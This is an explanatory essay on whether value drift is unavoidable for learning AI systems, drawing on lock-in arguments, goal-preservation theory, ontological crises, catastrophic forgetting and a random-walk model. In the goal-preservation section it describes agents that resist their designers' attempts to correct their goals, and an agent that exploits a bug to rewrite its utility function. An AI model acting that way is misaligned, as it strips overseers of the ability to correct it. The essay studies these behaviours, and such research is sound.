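# Whether value drift is unavoidable for any intelligent system that learns and reacts on a characteristic timescale

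## The hypothesis and what it claims

Value drift is a change in what a person, an institution or a machine ultimately aims at that its earlier self would not have endorsed. People's values can drift as they age, keep different company or face new circumstances. According to the Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* (2024), a short reference entry on a site for AI safety researchers, an AI system could drift if it starts to interpret its goals differently as it learns and interacts with the world.

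One hypothesis is that value drift is unavoidable in any intelligent system that learns, and that the time a system's values take to change is a fixed multiple of the time it takes to learn and react. If so, a machine able to compete with humans would have to learn at least as quickly as they do, and its values would drift at least about as quickly as theirs, however carefully its makers built it.

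If the hypothesis is true, nobody can build a powerful AI system to guard a constitution or a religion and expect it to be guarding the same thing a few centuries later. If it is false, that may be possible, and someone could as easily use such a system to preserve a tyranny.

### Where the question arose

The question comes out of a debate about lock-in, a state in which some feature of the future, such as the values of those in power, has become very unlikely to change. Many past rulers wanted their arrangements to last forever. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) suggested that none succeeded because rulers die, one generation replaces another, and governments have limited control over what happens under their rule. Digital minds need not age or die, and their owners could run them in a virtual environment that resets to an earlier saved state whenever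 some key property changes. Karnofsky thought lock-in lasting billions of years was a real possibility, but conceded that the argument for it was among the less developed parts of a longer series.

For the technical side, Karnofsky linked to the physicist Jess Riedel's informal *Value lock-in notes* (25 July 2021), which argue that digital error correction (keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo changes) could produce extreme stability. *What is Lock-In?*, a working paper from the group Formation Research, attributes to Riedel a definition of lock-in with two conditions. A single decision-making agency, in the form of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), must be at the top of the world order, and that agency must have stable values. The hypothesis about drift directly challenges the second condition. Neither Karnofsky nor *What is Lock-In?* credits Riedel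 with any claim about how fast values must change, and it is unclear who first proposed a fixed ratio between drifting and learning.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest statement of the case for lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues argue that once there is AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, people could build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They consider some steps of the argument solid, such as the claim that information can be stored without loss. They are less sure that the AI systems' goals would stay the same. An AI system that acts in the world has to keep learning facts and revising its rules of thumb, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, some of that learning might change them. Finnveden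 and colleagues expect that an institution could practically eliminate such drift if it wanted to. They had no argument that ruled out every source of drift, but they also knew of no particular credible objection to total stability. A law tying drift to learning would be such an objection.

Some arguments for permanence do not consider what happens inside the machines. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a possible future in which no major inventions are left to threaten those in power, better forecasting keeps them from losing power by mistake, and star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. These conditions would protect whoever is in charge from outsiders, but would not prevent a gradual change in what they want.

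### Learning, changing one's mind, and drifting

In a talk recorded in the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, the economist Robin Hanson said that decision theory separates a decision into two components, values and beliefs about facts. Beliefs should change as one learns about the world. In the textbook picture, values define what a decision is meant to achieve, and facts alone give no reason to change them.

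Suppose a doctor goes into medicine to relieve suffering. When a trial shows that a favourite drug does nothing, the doctor stops prescribing it. The doctor's belief and plan have changed, but the aim has not. Later the doctor reads about pain in animals, thinks it over for a year, and concludes that their suffering matters too. This widens the aim, and it is an endorsed value change if the younger doctor would have accepted that way of reaching a new view. Finally, after two decades of running a crowded ward, the doctor cares mostly about clearing beds. Only this last change is value drift, because no argument led to it and the younger doctor would have been appalled.

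Other writers draw the same distinction in different terms. Brian Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, defines goal preservation as the prevention of drift, except perhaps for changes the agent would endorse under its current goals. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing*, distinguishes two possible aims for an AI system that rewrites itself. Under goal stability, its top-level goals stay the same, while under "moderated goal evolution", the system changes them within limits. Finnveden and colleagues think it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could have very different values in a thousand years without having drifted.

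It is harder to tell the two kinds of change apart in practice. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three grounds for suspecting that an AI system has drifted after taking in new information:

- The original version stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see a contradiction with what the later version wants.
- The original version hears a short but faithful summary of what the later version wants, and is confident that its successor has broken a rule it never wanted broken.
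- Copies of the original receive the same evidence and arguments in different orders and come to different judgments, though by their own lights the order ought not to matter.

Giving the original version a fair hearing is difficult because, as they admit, a summary that omits a crucial fact can easily make a good decision sound terrible. The original should therefore set a very high bar for condemning its successor. The experiment with copies is cleaner, but it works only on digital minds, since nobody can rerun a human life with the arguments in a different order.

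Petersen (2020) observes in *Machines learning values* that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. If the doctor has such a standard, one might say it was the real value all along and nothing final has changed. If the doctor has none, it is hard to see what "endorsing" a new final value could mean. For most purposes, we can set this difficulty aside and ask what the earlier self would in fact accept after hearing the reasons. But the answer may depend on which earlier self we ask. A system could take a hundred small steps, each acceptable to the version just before it, and arrive somewhere the version at the start would have rejected. To test the hypothesis, we therefore have to compare the system at the start of the period with the system at its end.

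Tomasik remarks that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion and gender equality. Their horror would indicate that European values drifted only if it remained after they heard a fair account of how later generations came to think as they did. Surveys and histories mostly record the total change in values, endorsed or not, so they tend to make drift look faster than it is.

### The formula and its three claims

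The hypothesis fits on one line:

drift timescale = *k* × reaction timescale

The reaction timescale is the time a system takes to learn from a change in its surroundings and adjust its behaviour. The drift timescale is the time its values take to change by some stated, noticeable amount. Their quotient, the drift ratio *k*, has no units. The hypothesis is that *k* is roughly the same for every competitive learner, human or artificial. A competitive learner is one that can hold its own economically or militarily against humans and other AI systems.

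Three separate claims sit inside that line, and each could fail while the others stood:

1. Learners must drift. No system can go on learning indefinitely and keep its values as they were.
2. The ratio is fixed. Learners that differ greatly in speed and design still have about the same *k*.
3. Competition forbids slowness. A system cannot buy itself stable values by learning slowly, because faster rivals would overtake it.

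The claim that learners must drift starts from the premise that learning cannot stop. *My AGI Threat Model*, an essay about a hypothetical agent that learns by reward, treats it as unavoidable that the agent will keep updating its learned parts after its makers put it to work, including the value function, which scores how good a situation or an idea is. This updating need not be drift, because a value function can become a better estimate of the same goal, just as a doctor can become a better judge of which drugs work. The claim also requires that learning alters the goal itself and that nobody could build a capable learner whose goal is stored apart from what learning alters, so a single learner of that kind would refute it.

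The fixed ratio is the most ambitious part of the hypothesis, and it needs a common mechanism to be plausible. Human drift doesn't obviously have one. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that change people's goals: bodily conditions such as hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Only the last is plainly a matter of learning. Ageing would presumably continue at much the same pace in someone who learned nothing new for years. They add that these tendencies probably exist because they were useful to our ancestors, and that developers who understood how training forms an AI system's goals could reduce or remove them. If a large share of human drift comes from ageing, a machine that learns as fast as a human could well have a much higher *k*.

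For most purposes the hypothesis could be weaker here. We can conclude that a competitive machine drifts at least as fast as humans do if no learner's ratio is much higher than the human one, even if the ratio varies between learners. An upper limit on *k* is easier to believe than a constant *k*, and it is also what a designer would most want to exceed.

The claim about competition is of a different kind because it concerns the world around the learner. A system without rivals could adapt arbitrarily slowly. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution with no serious rivals could halt technological progress, after which it would have little left to learn. Karnofsky thought competition between societies was the source of change that new technology was least likely to remove. The hypothesis needs a more specific claim, that slow learning in particular puts a system at a disadvantage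 against its rivals and that those rivals continue to exist.

Some made-up numbers illustrate how much depends on each claim. Suppose *k* is 30 and a system takes a month to adapt to a new situation. Its values then shift noticeably in thirty months. If the ratio is not fixed, and careful engineering can raise *k* to a million, the same system keeps its values for about 83,000 years. The claim that learners must drift still holds, but few people planning anything would care about drift that slow. If *k* stays at 30 but competition lets the system take a century to adapt, it keeps its values for 3,000 years, longer than almost any human institution has lasted.

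### What counts as a reaction

The value of 30 for *k* came from an assumption about which human activity to put on the right-hand side of the formula. "The time it takes to learn and react" could refer to several activities, whose durations differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose, for illustration, that human values shift noticeably in 30 years.

| What "reaction" means | Time a human takes | Implied *k* |
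|---|---|---|
| A reflex | 0.2 seconds | about 5 billion |
| Learning the rules of a board game | 1 hour | about 260,000 |
| Learning a new job | 1 year | 30 |

The choice changes the prediction for machines, because a machine may not be faster than a human by the same factor at every task. A machine might respond to a signal in a millisecond, learn the rules of a board game in a second, and learn a new job in a month. Its values should then shift in about 55 days if the ratio is taken from reflexes, three days if it is taken from board games, and two and a half years if it is taken from jobs. Until someone specifies which reaction is meant, the hypothesis is compatible with almost any observation.

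If learning causes drift, the reaction timescale has to be a timescale of learning, which excludes reflexes. Suppose a program answers in 0.2 seconds and never changes in response to anything it meets. If reflexes counted as reactions, the hypothesis would predict that the program's values will shift in 30 years, even though nothing inside it will have changed.

That still leaves timescales from an hour to a year or more. One reasonable choice is to measure the time needed for learning that competition rewards, such as mastering a new trade or adjusting to a rival's new technology, and to use the same task for the human and the machine. This puts *k* in the tens, perhaps the hundreds. However, the reaction timescale then depends on the environment as well as the system. Learning to farm takes some number of harvests, and a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a farmer would still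 have to wait for the crops to grow.

The left-hand side of the formula is also loosely defined, because it depends on what counts as a "noticeable amount" of drift. *What is Lock-In?* faces the same problem in defining stability, which requires some margin of error. For example, the Great Wall of China still counts as the same wall if a tenth of a percent of it has moved. How the margin affects the drift timescale depends on how the changes add up. If values move steadily in one direction, doubling the margin doubles the timescale. If they wander at random, their typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, so doubling the margin quadruples the timescale. Two systems can therefore have the same *k* at one margin but not at another, so a fair comparison has to fix the margin in advance and ideally report results for several.

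It also matters whose values shift in 30 years. Thirty years is roughly a human generation, and a society's values can change over that time without anybody changing their mind, because the old die and the young disagree with them. Karnofsky calls generational turnover "quite a big driver" of change in societies to date. This is a form of selection, in which a population's values change because holders of some values survive, spread or stay in place more than others. It is little evidence of what learning does to a single mind. A machine that is never replaced would not undergo generational turnover, so a value of *k* taken from the history of societies would exaggerate how fast it drifts. The human figure in the formula should be the rate at which individual people's values change while they go on learning.

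### Drift in calendar time

If the three claims hold, competitive AI systems would drift at least as fast as humans, although people sometimes state the hypothesis as drifting "as fast as humans". By the claim about competition, a competitive machine's reaction timescale is no longer than a human's. Multiplying both by the same *k* gives the machine a drift timescale that is also no longer than a human's, and it could be much shorter. With *k* at 30, the machine that learns a job in a month drifts in two and a half years, twelve times as fast as the humans it works beside. Both still change their values about once every thirty jobs learned.

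Much faster minds would make the gap extreme. Finnveden and colleagues quote Hanson's book *Age of Em*, about a society of emulated human brains running on computers, in which a typical emulation might live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year. If such minds also learned a thousand times as fast, and their values drifted at the human rate in subjective time, those values would shift noticeably every eleven calendar days, so within a month any human who had put them in charge of something would be relying on minds with noticeably different values.

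Solving the formula for *k* shows how far the hypothesis is from the view of those who believe in lock-in. A system that adapts in a month needs a *k* of at least 12 million to hold its values for a million years, compared with the illustrative human figure of 30. A designer who wants lock-in without slowing the system down therefore has to achieve a ratio about 400,000 times the human one, or find a design in which learning does not affect the goals at all.

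## Theory: agents that keep their goals separate from what they learn

Decision theory already describes such a design. An expected-utility agent has beliefs, which are probabilities that it revises as evidence comes in, and a utility function, which is a fixed rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. To choose an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Its goals are separable, meaning that it stores them apart from its beliefs and skills, so learning doesn't change them.

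### A learner that does not drift

Suppose an agent cares only about how many lives it saves, counts each life as 1, and has 1,000 dollars to give to one of two clinics. It knows that clinic B saves 8 lives per 1,000 dollars. It thinks there is a 90% chance that clinic A saves 10 and a 10% chance that A saves 5. The expected number of lives saved by A is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, which is more than 8, so the agent gives the money to A.

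Then an auditor reports that A saves only 5. The agent thinks an auditor would report this 99 times in 100 if it were true, and once in 100 if A really saved 10. To apply Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each earlier probability by the chance of such a report under that hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

- A saves 10: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, which rescales to 1/12.
- A saves 5: 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, which rescales to 11/12.

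The expected number of lives from A falls to about 5.4, and the agent switches to B.

The agent's priorities haven't changed, though someone who watched only where the money went might think they had. A life still counts for 1, and the earlier version of the agent would have made the same switch if it had seen the report. The agent's reaction timescale is a single audit and its drift timescale is infinite, so no finite *k* describes it.

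There is a well-known argument that capable agents will tend to keep their goals separate from what they learn. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro appeals to a theorem from economics that others can exploit an agent unless it acts as if it maximised expected utility and updated by Bayes' rule. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. Rivals have an incentive to find such weaknesses, so competition should push agents towards consistency.

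The theorem shows only that an agent chooses "as if" it were maximizing a utility function, so no part of the agent has to store one. The theorem also concerns the preferences an agent has at one time, so an agent could be consistent every day and still want something different each year (though a rival who saw the change coming might profit from it). The argument therefore gives a reason to expect consistent choices, but it is much less informative about whether learning can change the goals behind them.

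### Why such an agent would guard its goal

An agent that can rewrite its own code could also rewrite its utility function. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all advanced systems would avoid doing so, because they would judge the change by their current goals. An agent that loves books expects that a version of itself that wants to burn books would burn them. It considers that a terrible result, so it keeps its current goal.

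Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and found that it fails for two of the three kinds of agent they examined. At every step in their model, the agent chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function or policy (a rule for choosing actions) it will have at the next step. In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that gives everything the top score of 1.

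Suppose that each step counts for 0.9 as much as the one before, so that the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose also that honest chess earns 0.6 a step, for a total of 6, and that after the rewrite the agent's careless moves would earn 0.1 a step by the original standard, for a total of 1. The three agents then value their options differently:

| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | Behaviour it expects from its later self | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite |
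|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Same as before the rewrite | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Whatever the rewritten agent would do | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal at once. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing its goal, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone.

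Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of a realistic agent will act as well as the first version would have, judged by the first version's standard. The proof starts with a version that makes the best choices by that standard. If this version installed a successor that would choose worse after even one possible observation, its expected score would fall, because it gives every possible observation some probability. It therefore installs a successor that also makes the best choices, and the same reasoning applies to that successor. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain.

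The theorem holds under these conditions:

- The agent scores every future with its present utility function.
- It knows what each modification would do to its later behaviour.
- Its first policy is exactly optimal.
- Neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility function depend on which modifications it has made.
- Events follow a course that the agent's own choices can produce. A later version might act badly in situations that its plan should never reach.
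- Nobody else modifies the agent.

These are strong conditions, and no physical machine meets the third in a complicated world. The more important limit here is that the theorem covers only deliberate modification. In this framework a policy maps the agent's whole history to an action, so an agent that acts differently after new evidence is still following the same policy. Everitt and colleagues say that standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning do not count as self-modifying. The theorem thus assumes that ordinary learning leaves the utility function alone, and shows that the agent would not then deliberately undermine this arrangement. The doctor who came to care mostly about clearing beds never decided to, and an agent that wants to keep its goals might lose them in the same way.

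A realistic agent would also resist some changes that people might want, including its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers meant it to learn its values gradually, it might turn itself into an agent that no longer learns them. Everitt and colleagues add that it might stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers its expected score. That could leave it with a wrong picture of the world and at a disadvantage against rivals who keep experimenting.

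Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a different function. Storing a very large utility function might take so many resources that the agent deletes parts it expects never to need. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict may gain by giving itself a real desire for revenge and showing this to its enemies, because its threat to retaliate is then credible. This would be an endorsed value change, since the earlier self chooses it for its own reasons. Competition can therefore change the values of an agent with perfectly separable goals, even if the agent learns nothing that disturbs them.

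### When learning replaces the concepts

So far the agent has learned new facts about things it already had concepts for, but learning can also replace the concepts. *Ontological crisis*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of the goals that came with the faith no longer make sense. An ontology here is the set of things and states in an agent's model of the world.

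de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. The utility function is intact, down to the last symbol, but the agent's new model may contain nothing for it to apply to. Error correction in storage would not help, because no symbol has changed.

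de Blanc's solution is to translate the goal, using a map from the new ontology to the old one. The example is a robot in a corridor. It believes the corridor has four locations, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The method works as follows:

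1. Write each ontology as a list of states, with the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and what the robot sees in each state.
2. Look for a map that assigns to each new state a set of probabilities over the old states, and a second map that goes the other way.
3. Check how well each model can stand in for the other. Take a new state, translate it into old states, use the old model to predict what a step to the right would do, and translate the answer back. It should match what the new model predicts directly. Do the same for the other action, for the reverse direction and for what the robot sees.
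4. Add up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and adjust the maps little by little until the total stops falling.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in the map.

de Blanc ran this search ten times from random starting points and kept the best result. The third column below shows the utilities that follow for the robot's actual goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, invented here for comparison, that scored the old locations 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

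| New location | Old location | Utility for "stand at the right end" | Utility for the graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For its actual goal, the robot should walk to the new right end, as most people would expect. Its earlier self would surely accept this, so its values have not drifted. The graded goal is harder, because its designer might have wanted every step to the right to be worth the same amount, which would give 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. The two versions agree everywhere in the old corridor, so the robot cannot use the old utility function to choose between them. Even the simple goal is somewhat ambiguous, because "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" used to be the same place. De Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, one could argue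 for stopping one step short of the new end.

If the old goal can be translated in several ways, the robot has to make a choice that its earlier self never considered. Two copies of the robot might choose differently, which is one of the warning signs of drift that Finnveden and colleagues list. Over many revisions, these small choices could take an agent far from its original goal. One precaution would be to translate the original goal directly into each new ontology, instead of working from the latest translation.

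de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the search becomes impractical when the models are large. So it proves that some goals can survive a change of concepts, and leaves open how an agent would do this for a goal such as human welfare.

Ontological crises also give little support to a fixed drift ratio. They occur only when learning replaces the concepts in which an agent expresses its goal, which most learning doesn't do. The clinic agent can study thousands of audits without revising its idea of a life, while an agent with the temperature goal might go through a crisis in its first week of studying physics. If such crises were the main source of drift, *k* would depend on the agent's goal, and two agents that learn equally fast could have very different ratios.

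Designers can avoid a crisis altogether in two ways. One is to define utility over the agent's inputs and outputs, which stay the same whatever theory the agent adopts. Everitt and colleagues define it over histories of actions and observations, so their theorem holds even if the agent's concepts change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory for a reward signal, because designers care about the outside world and the signal is only a proxy for it. The other way is to give the agent a long list of possible ontologies at the start, with the goal already translated into each one. Learning then only shifts probability among them. But this works only if the list includes every ontology the agent will ever need.

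### Must a creative mind revise its goals?

Critical rationalists deny that any such list could be complete. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they hold that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticise the guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating can at best choose among existing guesses or fine-tune them, and cannot produce new ones. General intelligence therefore needs creativity, and creativity needs access to the whole space of ideas. On this view, objectives are also ideas, which a thinker creates and improves while thinking. In a passage quoted on the LessWrong page *Creative blocks*, Deutsch calls the Bayesian picture "especially perverse" for an AGI's values.

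Deutsch contrasts a chess program with a general intelligence that plays chess. The program improves because its programmers restrict it more and more to lines of play that lead to checkmate. The general intelligence might choose an interesting move over a winning one, invent another game, or refuse to play. In Deutsch's view, making its goal unchangeable would cripple the ability that makes it general. As evidence, Deutsch claims that prehistoric societies suppressed new ideas so thoroughly that almost nothing improved for hundreds of thousands of years.

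If Deutsch is right, a generally intelligent system cannot have separable goals. That would not establish the hypothesis about drift, because a mind that changes its goals because it found a good criticism of them has undergone something close to endorsed value change. The argument also doesn't establish how quickly this must happen.

The prehistoric example is also weak evidence about fixed goals, because Deutsch describes societies that punished every kind of novelty, including better tools. A mind with one unchangeable final goal could still be free to invent any means of achieving it.

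Eli Tyre's *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk* accepts much of the critical rationalist position, including that an AGI's goals would be ideas in memory like its other ideas. Tyre expects many of these goals to change, but disagrees with critical rationalists about how goals are criticised. In Tyre's account, people judge a goal by other things they already want. A student deciding whether to become a doctor asks whether medicine will bring happiness, save lives or please their parents. An argument that another career would put more orange objects in the world would not persuade a student who does not care about orange objects. Tyre concludes that some sets of goals would survive any amount of criticism. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips could consider every moral argument ever written, and would judge each by whether accepting it led to more paperclips.

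Tyre adds that critical rationalists cannot easily call such a machine impossible, because they believe that a universal computer can run any program, and a paperclip maximiser would be a program. They could answer that a program unable to question its final goal is not generally intelligent. That would make their claim true by definition, but it would leave open whether such a machine could outcompete people.

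The evidence from humans is less convincing. Tyre reports that workshop participants with high and low sex drives both tended to want to stay as they were. But the worksheet asked whether they would press a button that made everyone in the world asexual or one that made everyone bisexual, rather than whether they would change themselves. The document is also missing the discussion most relevant here, about agents that confuse their means with their ends and drift by accident. A bracketed note marks where Tyre meant to include it.

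In the comments under the blog post *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) answered a reader who argued that building an AGI with chosen values means enslaving it. He replied that by the same reasoning it would be wrong to bring up children to share our values, and that all of us got our goals from genes, upbringing and surroundings we did not choose. This is a fair answer to the charge of slavery, but it does little to show that instilled goals last, since well-raised children often grow up to reject some of what their parents taught them.

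Recent AI research gives some evidence on whether new knowledge requires a free choice of goals. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026, while human researchers set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The systems contributed to a major discovery without choosing the problem. Deutsch could reply that a proof, like a checkmate, has a fixed test for success, and that the humans did the important part. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that he would be convinced by an AI system that solved quantum gravity and explained why it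 had picked that problem. Still, the proof shows that a system can be extremely useful on problems that other people choose, and such a system might compete very well without being a general intelligence in Deutsch's sense.

### From possible agents to agents that people can build

The clinic agent learns, but its goal would stay the same for as long as the program ran undamaged, and a programmer could write it in an afternoon. It is therefore false that every possible learner must drift. The claim can still be true of competitive learners, because a program that compares two clinics is not competitive.

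To run a health service, the agent would have to recognise a saved life. It would have to decide, for example, whether to count a patient who spends an extra week on a ventilator, or one who would have recovered anyway. The programmer can fix the rule that each life counts for 1, but the agent would probably have to learn from examples what falls under "life saved", and keep learning as medicine changed. If this learned category shifted, the agent would pursue something different even though its utility function had not changed. *The alignment stability problem*, an essay on keeping an AI system's goals steady over the long term, argues more generally that a capable agent will try to protect its goals, but if it keeps learning, it will probably change its understanding of what they mean.

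Omohundro was more hopeful about systems that begin without a clean separation. Their designers may bury the goals in a complicated algorithm, but a system that expects to modify itself has a reason to work out what its goals are and write them down explicitly. If so, goals might become more separable as systems become more capable. But the system has to read its own goals correctly before it protects them, or it will preserve a mistaken version.

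Humans, the only general intelligence that Finnveden and colleagues could examine, seem to have values spread across many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. Neural networks, which underlie today's leading AI systems, may be similar. A commenter on *The alignment stability problem* doubts that formal proofs about agents that pass their goals on to their successors apply to neural networks. Those proofs require a goal that the designer can identify, and a trained network may not contain one.

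## Theory: agents whose values are mixed with what they learn

The agent that compared two clinics stored its goal separately, so no audit could change it. A neural network has no separate place for a goal unless somebody builds one. It stores what it has learned in a single set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how strongly its simple units affect one another. For each example, training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error in the network's answer. Most weights contribute to many different answers. If a network has anything like values, they presumably depend on the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and geography, so learning geography might shift them. Such values are entangled, meaning spread over the same habits, concepts or parameters that learning changes.

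### How one lesson disturbs another

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 sums involving a one, such as 1 + 4, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on sums involving a two. After a single round, the network could no longer answer the old sums properly, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place such forgetting at one end of a trade-off. A learner needs plasticity to take in new knowledge and stability to keep what it already has. Too much plasticity lets new lessons keep overwriting old ones, while too much stability entrenches whatever the network learned first, so later lessons barely register. Mermillod and colleagues attribute forgetting to distributed storage, in which the traces of different lessons overlap.

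A little calculus shows what the overlap does. For each weight, the gradient of an error is the rate at which the error grows as that weight increases. To learn something new, the network subtracts from its weights a small multiple, η, of the gradient for the new material. The error on the old material then changes by approximately

change in old error = −η × (old gradient · new gradient)

where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. Take a network with only two weights:

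| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old gradient | 2 | −1 | |
| New gradient | 1 | 3 | |
| Product | 2 | −3 | −1 |

With η at 0.01, the error on the new material falls by 0.01 × (1² + 3²) = 0.10, and the error on the old material rises by 0.01. Only the change to the second weight raises the error on the old material. If the trainer changes only the first weight, the old error falls by 0.02, but the new error falls by only 0.01.

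In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) applied this arithmetic to language models with one to seven billion parameters. They split test questions into those a model already answered correctly and those it got wrong, then trained it on the second group. As the formula predicts, forgetting was concentrated among the questions in the first group whose gradients most strongly opposed those of the second. One model forgot 38% of the third with the strongest opposition and none of the third with the weakest. In most of the tests, between half and three quarters of the parameters contributed to forgetting.

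They then froze those parameters. With ordinary training, their smallest Qwen model had learned to answer 168 new questions on a general-knowledge test and forgotten how to answer 188 old ones. With the freezing rule, it again learned 168 but forgot none. Freezing usually helped in their experiments, although the two-weight example suggests that it should slow learning down. So learning does not have to cause forgetting, although *CRAFT* (2026), which presents another method against forgetting, calls the problem "an inherent consequence of fine-tuning" (further training of an already trained model).

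The same formula applies if the "old material" is a set of situations in which the network's answers reveal what it values. A negative sum means that the lesson erodes the values, a positive sum that it reinforces them, and a sum of zero that it leaves them unchanged, at least for small steps. Shared storage therefore makes drift possible but does not determine whether it happens or how fast. To protect values by the same method, however, a developer would need examples that capture them. Yang and colleagues got their near-perfect results when all the old questions were available for comparison, but nobody has a complete list of the situations in which a system's values will matter.

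Mermillod and colleagues list larger networks among the ways to reduce overlap between lessons. But *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that a learner with room for both old and new estimates still has to work out which should persist and which should follow current conditions. For the doctor, concern for patients should persist and opinions about drugs should follow the trials. Experience does not come labelled in this way, so the doctor may treat twenty years of pressure to clear beds as one more thing to adapt to.

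### Weights can move while behaviour stays the same

Many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour, so how much the weights have changed is a poor measure of value drift. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) argues from the same fact that the stability-plasticity dilemma, though real for a single connection, need not apply to the whole network.

Brains seem to use this freedom. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that followed the same neurons in animals for weeks or months. The set of neurons that responds to a familiar place or smell gradually changes, while the animal's behaviour stays stable. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. It is quite different from value drift, because the animal's behaviour need not change.

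Something similar happens in at least one language model. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 elements of Python through the training of the code-writing model OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element, he identified the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. For the 16 elements whose grammar constrains what comes next, he also measured how well the model predicted the next symbol. That performance had mostly settled within the first 4% of training, but the sets of neurons for all 169 elements were still changing at the end. By then, only 14% of the neurons in an early set still belonged to the current one, and removing the early set did no more measurable harm than removing neurons at random.

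A value could survive in the same way, as a steady pattern of choices produced by constantly changing mechanisms. But the model was trained on code throughout, so any change that damaged its grammar would have raised its error, and later updates would have tended to repair the damage. A value that training no longer tests gets no such repair. The doctor's concern for patients, for example, may go untested for years, even though every shift tests their knowledge of drug doses.

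### A model with random steps

The following model, invented for illustration, estimates how fast entangled values would drift if nothing repaired them. Nobody has fitted it to a real mind. A system's values are a point on a line, with the original values at zero. The system makes one learning update per reaction time, and as a side effect each update moves its values by a step of size *a* in a random direction. Drift counts as noticeable when the values are a distance *D* from zero. Both *a* and *D* measure differences in values rather than weights, for instance by how differently the system would choose in a fixed set of dilemmas.

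Suppose the values are at position *x*. A step to the right takes them to *x* + *a* and a step to the left takes them to *x* − *a*. The squares of these positions are *x*² + 2*ax* + *a*² and *x*² − 2*ax* + *a*², and their average is *x*² + *a*². So each update adds *a*² to the average squared distance from the start, wherever the values happen to be. After *n* updates the average squared distance is *na*², and the typical distance is *a*√*n*. This reaches *D* when *n* = (*D*/*a*)². With one update per reaction time, that number is the drift ratio:

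*k* = (*D*/*a*)²

*k* is 100 if each step is a tenth of a noticeable change, and 10,000 if each step is a hundredth. The illustrative human figure of 30, counted in jobs learned, corresponds to steps of about 18% of a noticeable change. The drift timescale is only a typical time, though, and individual systems vary a good deal by chance. After a quarter of that time, about one system in twenty is already beyond *D*.

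Holding values for a million years while adapting every month requires a ratio about 400,000 times the illustrative human one. Because the ratio varies with the inverse square of the size of each lesson's side effects, a designer could reach it in this model by making those side effects about 630 times smaller. That is still a large reduction, but much smaller than the ratio suggests.

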